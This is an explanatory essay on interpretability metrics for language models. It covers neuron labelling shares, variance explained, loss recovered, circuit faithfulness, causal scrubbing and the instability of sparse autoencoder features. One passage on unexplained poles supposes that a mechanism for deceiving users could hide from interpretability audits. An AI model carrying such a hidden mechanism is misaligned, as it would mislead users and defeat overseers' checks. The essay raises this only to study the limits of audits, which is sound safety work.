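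The remaining features changed from one training run to the next, but they included many interpretable concepts that single neurons don't represent. If the model uses those concepts, a researcher could label every neuron correctly and still miss them.

Some neurons are hard to describe with one label. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives three examples from the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to website styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third has an automated interpretability score of 0.93, the highest of the three, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single function. Three examples can't show how common such neurons are, and Cammarata would expect broad categories in a very small model anyway.

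### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

The news summary gives Hilton's percentage without a unit. A number that small could come from comparing the length of an explanation with the amount of information in the weights. Qwen3-32B's published dimensions are enough to work this out.

The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 in total. Its residual stream has 5,120 numbers at each position. Each neuron has three lists of weights (g, u and w) of that length, or 15,360 weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, one neuron takes up 245,760 bits.

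Suppose a researcher gives a neuron a ten-word label, such as "the Titanic, and more weakly other voyages and steam engines". At roughly 10 bits per word, which amounts to choosing each word from about a thousand, the label contains 100 bits. The neuron now counts as fully labelled, but the label contains only 0.04% as much information as the neuron's weights.

Now suppose that researchers have given 90% of the neurons a correct label, one each. The whole model has 32.8 billion weights, including those in the attention heads and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which belong to no neuron. The same achievement then gives very different percentages:

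| What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurons with a correct label | 90% |
| Weights that belong to a labelled neuron | 69% |
| Length of ten-word labels against the weights, at 4 bits per weight | 0.11% |
| Length of ten-word labels against the weights, at 16 bits per weight | 0.028% |
| Length of three-word labels against the weights, at 16 bits per weight | 0.008% |

The last figure is below Hilton's 0.01%. A wider model would reach 0.01% with longer labels, because each neuron has more weights for a label to cover. With a residual stream four times as wide, a ten-word label would cover only about 0.01% of its neuron's weights, even though researchers would understand the neuron just as well.

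Neither end of the table is a satisfactory measure. A count of labelled parts overstates understanding because it includes labels that explain nothing. Someone could truthfully label all 3,510 transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor "switch" and reach 100% without learning how the chip adds two numbers. The comparison of lengths understates understanding, partly because a short label can rely on what the reader already knows. "Titanic" is one word, but it brings to mind the ship, the iceberg and the year 1912. The comparison also includes many bits in the weights that matter little, since developers often store a model at 4 bits per weight and it works nearly as well.

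### How long should an explanation be?

An older estimate, posted on an online forum, was that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, again at 10 bits per word. It is based on the idea that human concepts make an explanation shorter than the model, but probably by no more than a factor of 1,000 in bits. The arithmetic implies that each weight holds about one bit that needs explaining.

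For Qwen3-32B, the same rule gives a minimum of about 3.3 million words. Ten-word labels for 90% of the neurons would come to 14.7 million words, more than four times the minimum. If all 16 bits of each weight counted, the minimum would be about 52 million words, far more than the labels contain. So whether the labels are long enough depends on how much of the information in a weight matters, and the forum estimate uses an assumed figure for that.

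Even under the generous assumption, labels long enough to pass the minimum would not fully explain the model. They would leave out the attention heads and would not describe how 1.6 million neurons work together. A minimum length can rule out explanations that are too short to be complete, but a bad explanation can also be long enough to pass.

The forum estimate also included a better safeguard against overly optimistic counts, which was to pick a part of the model at random and check whether one can almost always come to understand it very well. Researchers prefer to publish the neurons and circuits they managed to explain, so these examples are weak evidence about the rest. An audit of randomly chosen poles can avoid this selection bias for neurons.

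### What a percentage has to state

A claim that researchers understand X% of a model needs to specify whether that is a percentage of neurons, poles, single activations, weights or bits. For example, Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% for two unrelated concepts is a share of the sampled cases in which a neuron was active. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of neurons that have one function.

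The claim also needs a standard for "understand". A pole could count as understood because a person found a theme in its strongest examples, because a description predicted when it fires, or because simulated activations could replace the real ones. Cammarata's 90% is about the number of jobs, while the 95% and 73% from Tigges and colleagues are about prediction and replacement. For any of these, a reader needs to know how the researchers chose their sample, how weak an activation had to be before they ignored it, and when they treated two topics as one.

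How well a description fits a neuron also depends on the texts used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that mechanistic interpretability was originally meant in part to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may not fit it in those situations. In the same post, testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. "Top models" in Hilton's claim presumably includes models with unpublished architectures.

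A percentage counts every part equally unless it is weighted by importance. Qwen3-32B has 3,276,800 poles, so the 2% to 4% that Cammarata's team could not explain would be about 66,000 to 131,000 poles. If a mechanism for deceiving users needed only a few hundred, it could fit entirely within that remainder. It could also consist of poles that all have accurate, harmless labels, because labels for individual parts don't describe what the parts do together.

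So far, the 90% rests on Goodfire's own audits. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study to test it.

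## What does it mean to explain a share of a model's variance or performance?

Cammarata's 90% is a share of a model's parts. Most other percentages in interpretability papers come from replacing part of the model with an explanation and measuring how much of the activations or the model's performance remains. Many of these scores are above 90%, but the same reconstruction can score 97% on one scale and 1% on another.

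### Variance explained and sparsity

Let x be a layer's activations on one token and x̂ a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. To calculate the share of variance explained, researchers compare the autoencoder's errors with those of a much lazier method, which always gives the average activations, x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² means squaring every number in a list and adding up the squares. Each sum covers all the tokens in a test text. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that repeats the average for every token scores 0%.

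A dictionary can explain 100% of the variance by giving each number in the activations its own entry and copying the values across, as Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Researchers therefore also report sparsity, usually as L0, the average number of entries active on a token. A reconstruction that uses 50 of 65,000 entries per token is more informative than one that uses 1,000.

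Even the two numbers together can mislead. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible list of activations would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

A milder version of this works on real models. In a post on *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim sorted the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each list of activations with the average of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance in the two layers tested. Sparse autoencoders often explain more than 90%, but they use many more active entries. A commenter repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and got about 87% for clustering and 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active entries.

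Heimersheim doesn't count this weekend experiment as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. But it shows that clustering also explains most of the variance in activations, without adding features together. This weakens the argument that activations must be sums of a few features because a sparse autoencoder explains most of their variance.

Researchers also calculate the percentage in different ways. Suppose a test has only two tokens. The first token's activations are far from the average (a squared distance of 100), and the autoencoder reconstructs them with a squared error of 10. The second token's activations are close to the average (a squared distance of 1), and the squared error is 0.5. One method divides the total error by the total distance, 10.5 ÷ 101, which leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained and 90% explained. The other averages the two tokens' separate ratios,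 10% and 50%, which leaves 30% unexplained and 70% explained. Heimersheim prefers the first method, which matches the usual statistical definition, but found that two widely used software packages used the second. The choice rarely affects which of two autoencoders looks better, as long as both are scored the same way.

The share of variance explained is also hard to compare between models of different sizes, because the formula divides the squared error by the variance of the activations. A squared error of 10 leaves 80% of the variance explained if the total is 50, and 95% if the total is 200. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 blog post, reports that this effect can inflate the score in the middle layers of larger models while the reconstruction preserves their behaviour less well. The post recommends relying mainly on tests of behaviour.

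### Loss recovered

Researchers usually test behaviour by measuring how well the model still predicts text. They run the model up to one layer, replace the residual stream there with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then measure the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

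Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. With the reconstruction in place, the loss is 2.3, and the probability falls to about 10%. If the researchers set the whole residual stream to zero, the loss is 12.0, and the probability is about 6 in a million. That is worse than giving equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, which would produce a loss of 10.8.

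The loss recovered shows where the reconstruction falls between the wrecked model and the original:

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the part removed − original loss)

In this example it is (12.0 − 2.3) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 97%.

The score is high mainly because the model performs so badly with the part set to zero. If the researchers replaced the part with its average activations instead, the loss might rise only to 7.0, and the same reconstruction would then score 94%. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* lists both versions of the score. Arthur Conmy said his team used the zero version in a 2024 paper mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work.

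### What the same loss is worth in compute

Bushnaq argued that loss recovered gives people the wrong sense of scale. Lowering a loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more training than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5. A reconstruction that raises the loss by half a point therefore undoes much more training in a good model than in a poor one, and a percentage on a linear scale does not show this difference.

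An alternative is to ask how much compute someone would need to train a new model that predicts text as well as the model with the reconstruction in it. Developers can estimate this from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models grow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a standard form, introduced by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model couldn't get below, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. If a developer divides compute C well between a larger model and more text, the last two terms combine into one, and the law becomes loss = E + k/C^γ, where k and γ are constants.

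Suppose E is 1.7 and γ is 0.15, which are close to Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates. The original model's loss of 2.0 is 0.3 above the irreducible loss, and the reconstruction's loss of 2.3 is 0.6 above it, which is twice the gap. Under this law, cutting compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, also doubles the gap. A reconstruction that recovers 97% of the loss therefore performs like a model trained on about 1% of the compute.

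| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.03 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 2.12 | 98.8% | 10% |
| 2.30 | 97% | 1% |
| 3.00 | 90% | 0.006% |

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they put its reconstruction into GPT-4, the model predicted text as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they reported this only in a footnote because they thought even a very poor explanation could score highly on that measure.

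Bushnaq knew of no better result than this 10% and guessed that most sparse autoencoders were worth between 1% and 10%, or less. One person who replied agreed and wrote that comparing with zero ablation "gives misleadingly big numbers". These figures also come from reconstructing a single layer. Studying a circuit of features requires reconstructing several layers at once, which may lower performance further. The VPD result of 8% to 27% is a similar kind of figure for a much smaller model, although VPD replaces weights throughout the network.

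Compute equivalence also has weaknesses. Conmy objected that it is expensive, since researchers need to know how smaller models of the same kind perform. Many developers have already trained those smaller models, however. The result also depends heavily on the scaling law. If the irreducible loss in the example were 1.5 instead of 1.7, the same reconstruction would be worth about 4% of the compute, and if the exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.15, it would be worth 0.1%. Outsiders often can't do the conversion because papers omit the original loss or how the researchers removed the part.

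Both scales also depend on average loss over ordinary text. In the discussion below Bushnaq's post, someone suggested that GPT-4 might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right with 95% of its circuits gone. A small rise in loss could then hide the fact that most of what makes the model interesting was gone. Participants proposed talking to the degraded model to see which abilities had suffered, an easy check that few researchers had tried.

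Neither scale measures whether a person can understand the dictionary entries. Gao's test for features and the simulations by Tigges and colleagues address this by running the model on activations predicted from written explanations.

### What the unexplained part contains

Researchers sometimes call the error of a sparse autoencoder, x − x̂, its dark matter. Some of this error should disappear as the dictionary grows. Suppose a dictionary for the four-neuron layer has no entry for printed text. On a photograph containing text, the error would be roughly the text direction, (0, 0, 1, 1), multiplied by the strength of the text feature. A researcher could predict this error by multiplying the activations by a fixed matrix, because the activations still contain the text feature.

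*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) searched for the best such matrix for autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The best matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. The paper calls this part the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

In the middle layers, a larger dictionary reduced only the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given sparsity, even when the dictionary grew by several orders of magnitude. If this continues, some error will remain however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues had seen signs of such a limit in GPT-4, where their curve for unexplained variance levelled off at 9%.

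Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in an autoencoder where both were about the same size, and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The second autoencoder's entries were also slightly less interpretable. The differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn.

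The nonlinear error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues also tried to improve the autoencoder without retraining its dictionary, using a slower search to choose which entries should be active for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

They also found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a researcher can predict which text a large dictionary will handle badly before training it. But this also means that a dictionary with a good overall score can be consistently poor on one kind of text, and a safety team would need to check whether that includes the text it cares about.

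### Better reconstruction and better dictionaries

Until 2025, researchers mostly judged a new design by whether it reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether these improvements carried over to anything else. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The next year, one of the developers of the benchmark tested whether six of its measures, including a later variant of one, could be trusted, in Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

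| Measure in SAEBench | What it tests | Result of Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place | Used only as a reference |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a label when an entry is active | Repeatable, but poor at separating similar designs |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few entries are enough to detect a known concept | Tracks true quality fairly well. A later version with 113 datasets is the most reliable measure |
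| RAVEL | Whether changing some entries can move Paris to Japan without changing its language | One of its scores is repeatable and separates similar designs slightly |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few entries stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession | Unreliable |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the entries for one concept leaves similar concepts alone | Unreliable |
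| Absorption | Whether an entry misses cases that its label should cover | Not audited |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some entries removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | Not audited |

Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. Their main example was the Matryoshka autoencoder. It contains several nested dictionaries, and training requires the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations without the larger ones. This encourages the autoencoder to keep broad features, such as "starts with S", alongside narrow ones. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than some simpler designs, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures.

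When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 entries to 65,000, most designs improved on loss recovered and automated interpretability but scored worse on absorption and SCR. The best sparsity also depended on the measure, since entries were often easier to interpret when fewer were active, but reconstruction improved when more were.

Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best were SCR and TPP, which Chanin later advised researchers not to use. Chanin ran each measure several times on the same autoencoder, tracked scores during training, and tested three of the measures on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. At one setting, the TPP score averaged 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores had to differ by 0.083 for one run of the measure on each to reliably tell them apart. At another, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better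 than a trained one.

The artificial activations also let Chanin build a perfect dictionary, with the true direction and strength of every feature it covered. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above it.

The remaining measures, especially absorption, where Matryoshka had a large advantage, still support Karvonen and colleagues' conclusion. Differences between similar designs are much less certain. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version did best for each starting point.

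Researchers can measure reconstruction precisely, but their measures of a dictionary's usefulness are often too noisy to guide small improvements. Even a repeatable measure can be too easy to do well on. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and a test of editing the model's behaviour.

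### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep it, ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of one behaviour remains. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object.

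In the proposed circuit, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this information to a final group of heads, which therefore attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary", as the answer.

The researchers measured performance, F, by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary" and averaging the result over many sentences. For the whole model, F(M) was 3.56. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining performance, F(C), differed from F(M) by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

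That figure covers only attention heads. The researchers left all the blocks of ordinary neurons switched on and didn't count them as part of the circuit. When they ablated all of these blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads reach 87% with help from a large part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover.

Faithfulness can also be high when a circuit misses half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, either of which can find the right name on its own. A researcher who discovers only one would measure nearly 100% faithfulness. This was a practical worry, because when the researchers ablated all the main heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5%. Backup heads that had done little of this work before took over.

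They therefore added a second criterion, completeness. For any set of heads K in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the whole model equally:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example with two circuits, let K be the entire first circuit. Removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, so it fails, while the full model still works because it has the second circuit. The incompleteness is therefore large.

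A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of heads. The researchers tried random sets, whole groups of similar heads, and sets that a step-by-step search chose to maximize incompleteness. Their circuit did well on many sets, but the search found some on which the circuit behaved very differently from the model. VPD's search for damaging combinations applies the same principle to pieces of weight matrices.

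The whole model would pass the faithfulness and completeness tests perfectly. The third criterion, minimality, excludes it by requiring every head in the circuit to matter. Removing a single head may not show that it matters, because a backup head makes no difference while the main heads are working. The researchers therefore had to find a set of other heads for each head whose removal made that head important.

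### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all three tests even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts do, since the tests only measure which parts matter. In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing, which tests the explanation itself. If, according to the explanation, a difference between two inputs doesn't matter to a part of the network, swapping that part's activation between the two inputs shouldn't change the result.

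The car detector from the photograph network is small enough to show each step. The hypothesis is that the car neuron adds the activations of a window-detecting neuron and a wheel-detecting neuron, and that nothing else affects its activation.

1. The researcher writes down which neuron corresponds to each step of the explanation, and what information each neuron is supposed to carry. Here the window neuron carries only whether the photograph has windows, and the wheel neuron only whether it has wheels.
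2. They choose a photograph to test, such as the side view of a car.
3. They replace the window neuron's activation with its activation on a different photograph that also has windows, such as a house.
4. They replace the wheel neuron's activation with its activation on another photograph that has wheels, such as a bicycle.
5. They replace the activation of every neuron that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its activation on a photograph chosen at random.
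6. If the hypothesis also says how the window and wheel neurons work, they repeat the process on the neurons that feed into them.
7. They run the rest of the network, repeat all of this for many photographs, and compare the average loss with the original.

If the house gives 0.9 for windows and the bicycle gives 0.8 for wheels, the car neuron computes 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.5, just as it did for the real car. Suppose instead that the window neuron responds mainly to car windows, and the house gives only 0.3. The sum is then below the threshold, so the car neuron outputs zero, and the researcher learns that the window neuron carries more information than hypothesized. Plain ablation would have missed this, because switching off the window neuron stops the car detector in both cases.

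Chan and colleagues reported the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss of a model whose outputs are paired with the wrong inputs. A vague hypothesis can score well. For example, a hypothesis that says only that the whole network matters leaves nothing to swap and scores 100%, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of how specific the hypothesis is. Two mistakes in a hypothesis can also cancel out. And because the method samples swaps at random and averages the results, it may miss a rare combination that would show the explanation is wrong.

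### What replaces the missing parts

In all of these tests, the researcher has to choose what replaces the parts of the model outside the explanation. For the GPT-2 circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps anything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore only had to select the right name. If the researchers had used zeros, it would also have had to predict that the next word was a name.

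Besides choosing the replacement, researchers decide whether to ablate whole heads or single connections between heads, and whether to do so at every position in the text or only at some. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores for published circuits were very sensitive to these seemingly minor choices. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

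So "87% faithful" is incomplete in the same way as "97% of the loss recovered". Someone could find a more faithful circuit for the same task by changing the ablation, without learning anything new about GPT-2.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

One remedy is for everyone to use the same test. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, models and scoring. The benchmark has two tracks and covers five models and four tasks, including indirect object identification.

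In the first, a method has to find the parts of the model and the connections that matter most for a task. The score resembles loss recovered:

faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with everything ablated) ÷ (whole model's performance − performance with everything ablated)

The share of a model's performance that a circuit recovers can exceed 100%. For example, GPT-2 has heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit without them could do the task better than GPT-2 does. Such a circuit would be useful to someone who wanted the best performance on the task, but it wouldn't match how GPT-2 behaves. The benchmark therefore reports two numbers, one for how well the circuit performs and one for how closely it matches the whole model. Both combine results from circuits of many sizes, so picking a favorable size can't raise a method's score.

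Two families of methods did best on this track. Attribution methods use the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes) to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, which is much faster than ablating connections one at a time. Mask optimisation gives every connection an adjustable switch and trains the switches to turn off as many connections as possible while preserving the behaviour.

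In the second track, a method has to find where the model stores a variable used in its computation, such as which of two names appeared first. The best method was distributed alignment search, in which researchers specify the variable and train a search for directions that carry it. They test those directions by copying the activity along them from one prompt to another and checking whether the output changes as it should. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

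Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because researchers specify the variable to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without that information. A method that needs this information can't discover a variable nobody has thought of. But the sparse autoencoder's result against neurons is harder to excuse, since neurons aren't fitted to a specified variable either.

Methods differ clearly on the benchmark, and newer ones tend to do better, which its developers see as evidence that the field has made real progress. This is a reasonable conclusion about the tools for locating parts. The results are weaker evidence of progress in explanation, because a method can win the first track without anybody knowing what the parts do. In 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a broader framework that would judge interpretability claims along five dimensions, but researchers would still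 have to agree to use it.

A shared benchmark also can't show how a circuit performs on prompts the benchmark leaves out. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2, using an automatic method to find a separate circuit for each of several kinds of prompt. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. One circuit, found from ordinary prompts with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on that kind of prompt and −0.62 on prompts with three people, where it did worse than ablating everything. The best score for any circuit on any kind of prompt was 0.42.

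These numbers don't refute the 87% from 2022, because that circuit was made of whole, hand-picked heads, could use all the neurons, and was tested with a different ablation. Larger automatic circuits may also do better than ones limited to 5% of the connections. But both studies were attempts to explain the same behaviour in the same small model.

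## Do independent analyses of the same model agree?

Two teams can each get a high faithfulness score and still describe the same model differently. Unless one description can be translated into the other, at least one reflects the method as much as the model. Comparing independent analyses is therefore the most direct test of convergence, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, though, because two analyses can share a mistake.

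### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

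The entries have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each entry with one in the other dictionary, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each entry has one direction it reads from the activations and another it writes into the reconstruction. An entry counted as shared if matching by each direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees) both times.

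Only 42% of the entries were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on the small model, and on average about 35% of a dictionary's entries still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts which texts activate the entry. The closest entry in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Training a single dictionary therefore misses features that another seed would have found.

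Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that better design can fix much of this. They averaged the similarity of all matched pairs instead of counting the pairs above a cutoff. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of entries active, reached 0.80 on another layer of Pythia-160M. This is close to a best case, because they picked the settings that gave the highest consistency. They also found TopK more consistent than the older design with a sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose had found it less consistent. The two studies compared the designs on different models and with different measures, so it is hard to say which result is more general.

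Song and colleagues also adapted a theorem to explain when two runs should agree. It applies to dictionaries in which no list of activations can be built in two ways from the permitted number of entries. If two such dictionaries perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, they must be identical except for the order and scale of their entries. The six features in the four-neuron layer fail the theorem's uniqueness condition because cars plus printed text gives the same activations as dogs plus faces.

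The theorem also requires very many examples. By its formula, with three entries active at a time, 16 entries need about 940,000 examples and 16,384 entries need about 10^24. No one can collect 10^24 examples, so the theorem shows why agreement is possible but doesn't guarantee it for a real model.

Two runs can also disagree without either being wrong. In artificial data with 80 true features, dictionaries with 160 entries matched those features well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77). A dictionary with spare entries can approximate the same feature in several good ways, and each run may produce a different one.

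Rare features were the least consistent. In the Pythia dictionaries, the most frequently active entries had an average similarity of 0.96 across runs, and the rarest had 0.51. More training data helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for the model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of the entries strictly matched that dictionary, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at these smaller amounts, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features have stopped changing.

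### The same space, divided differently

The most informative study of this instability is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

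The unstable features mattered less to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of each kind, and removing stable features did far more damage, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely those are active. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

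Together, the unstable features cover much the same part of the activation space in every run, so their directions aren't random, but each run divides that part differently. Suppose a model represents something as a position in a room. One dictionary might describe the position with three directions along the room's edges, and another with three directions at odd angles to them. Both could describe every position exactly, even if no direction in one came within 46 degrees of any direction in the other.

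This explains much of the disagreement, at least in the small models that Gerasimov and colleagues used in their main experiments. It is less reassuring about rare features, because a feature that matters only in an emergency would barely affect average performance on ordinary text, and their test would class it as unimportant.

| Study | Dictionaries compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
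| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries, different seeds | Entries with a close match in both directions | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 entries, different seeds | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 entries, different seeds | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 entries, 96 seeds | Average chance that an entry reappears in another run | 75% |
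| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 50 million and 500 million tokens | Entries that strictly match | 29% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of entries are shared, and Gerasimov and colleagues used an easier test than Paulo and Belrose did, because they compared only the directions that entries write.

Analyses can also agree because of how they were set up. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of dictionaries. The Google DeepMind team behind the collection told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in it had started from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on this.

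### Many circuits for one logic gate

Circuits have a similar problem, and researchers can see how large it can be in very small networks, where they can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for A without B and for B without A, and outputs 1 if either is true.

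Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that compute XOR by themselves. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings consistent with its activations, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested each location by copying its activations from one input to another, as in distributed alignment search. They found 159 locations that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

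As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

XOR may exaggerate the problem. It has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, and the circuits only had to give the right answers when run on their own. The completeness test from the GPT-2 study would probably rule out some of them. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, and a language model must learn a great many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, and choosing the simplest explanation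 still left more than one.

According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

### How any algorithm can match any network

An algorithm's intermediate results may be spread across many neurons. Researchers who use the copying test on language models therefore first pass the activations through an alignment map, a reversible function meant to gather each result in one place. They replace that part with its value from another input, reverse the map and run the rest of the model. Distributed alignment search normally restricts the map to a rotation.

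Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task, under a few conditions that real networks seem to meet fairly well. The most important condition is that no layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations. Another is that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.

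With no limit on its complexity, the map can work like an enormous lookup table:

1. The activations are different for every input, so the map can use them to identify the input.
2. The map works out what the algorithm's intermediate result would be for that input and puts it in a chosen place.
3. The researcher replaces this result with the one from another input.
4. The reversed map looks up activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

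The test succeeds, but the map carries out the algorithm. The network only has to preserve the input and turn the final activations into an answer.

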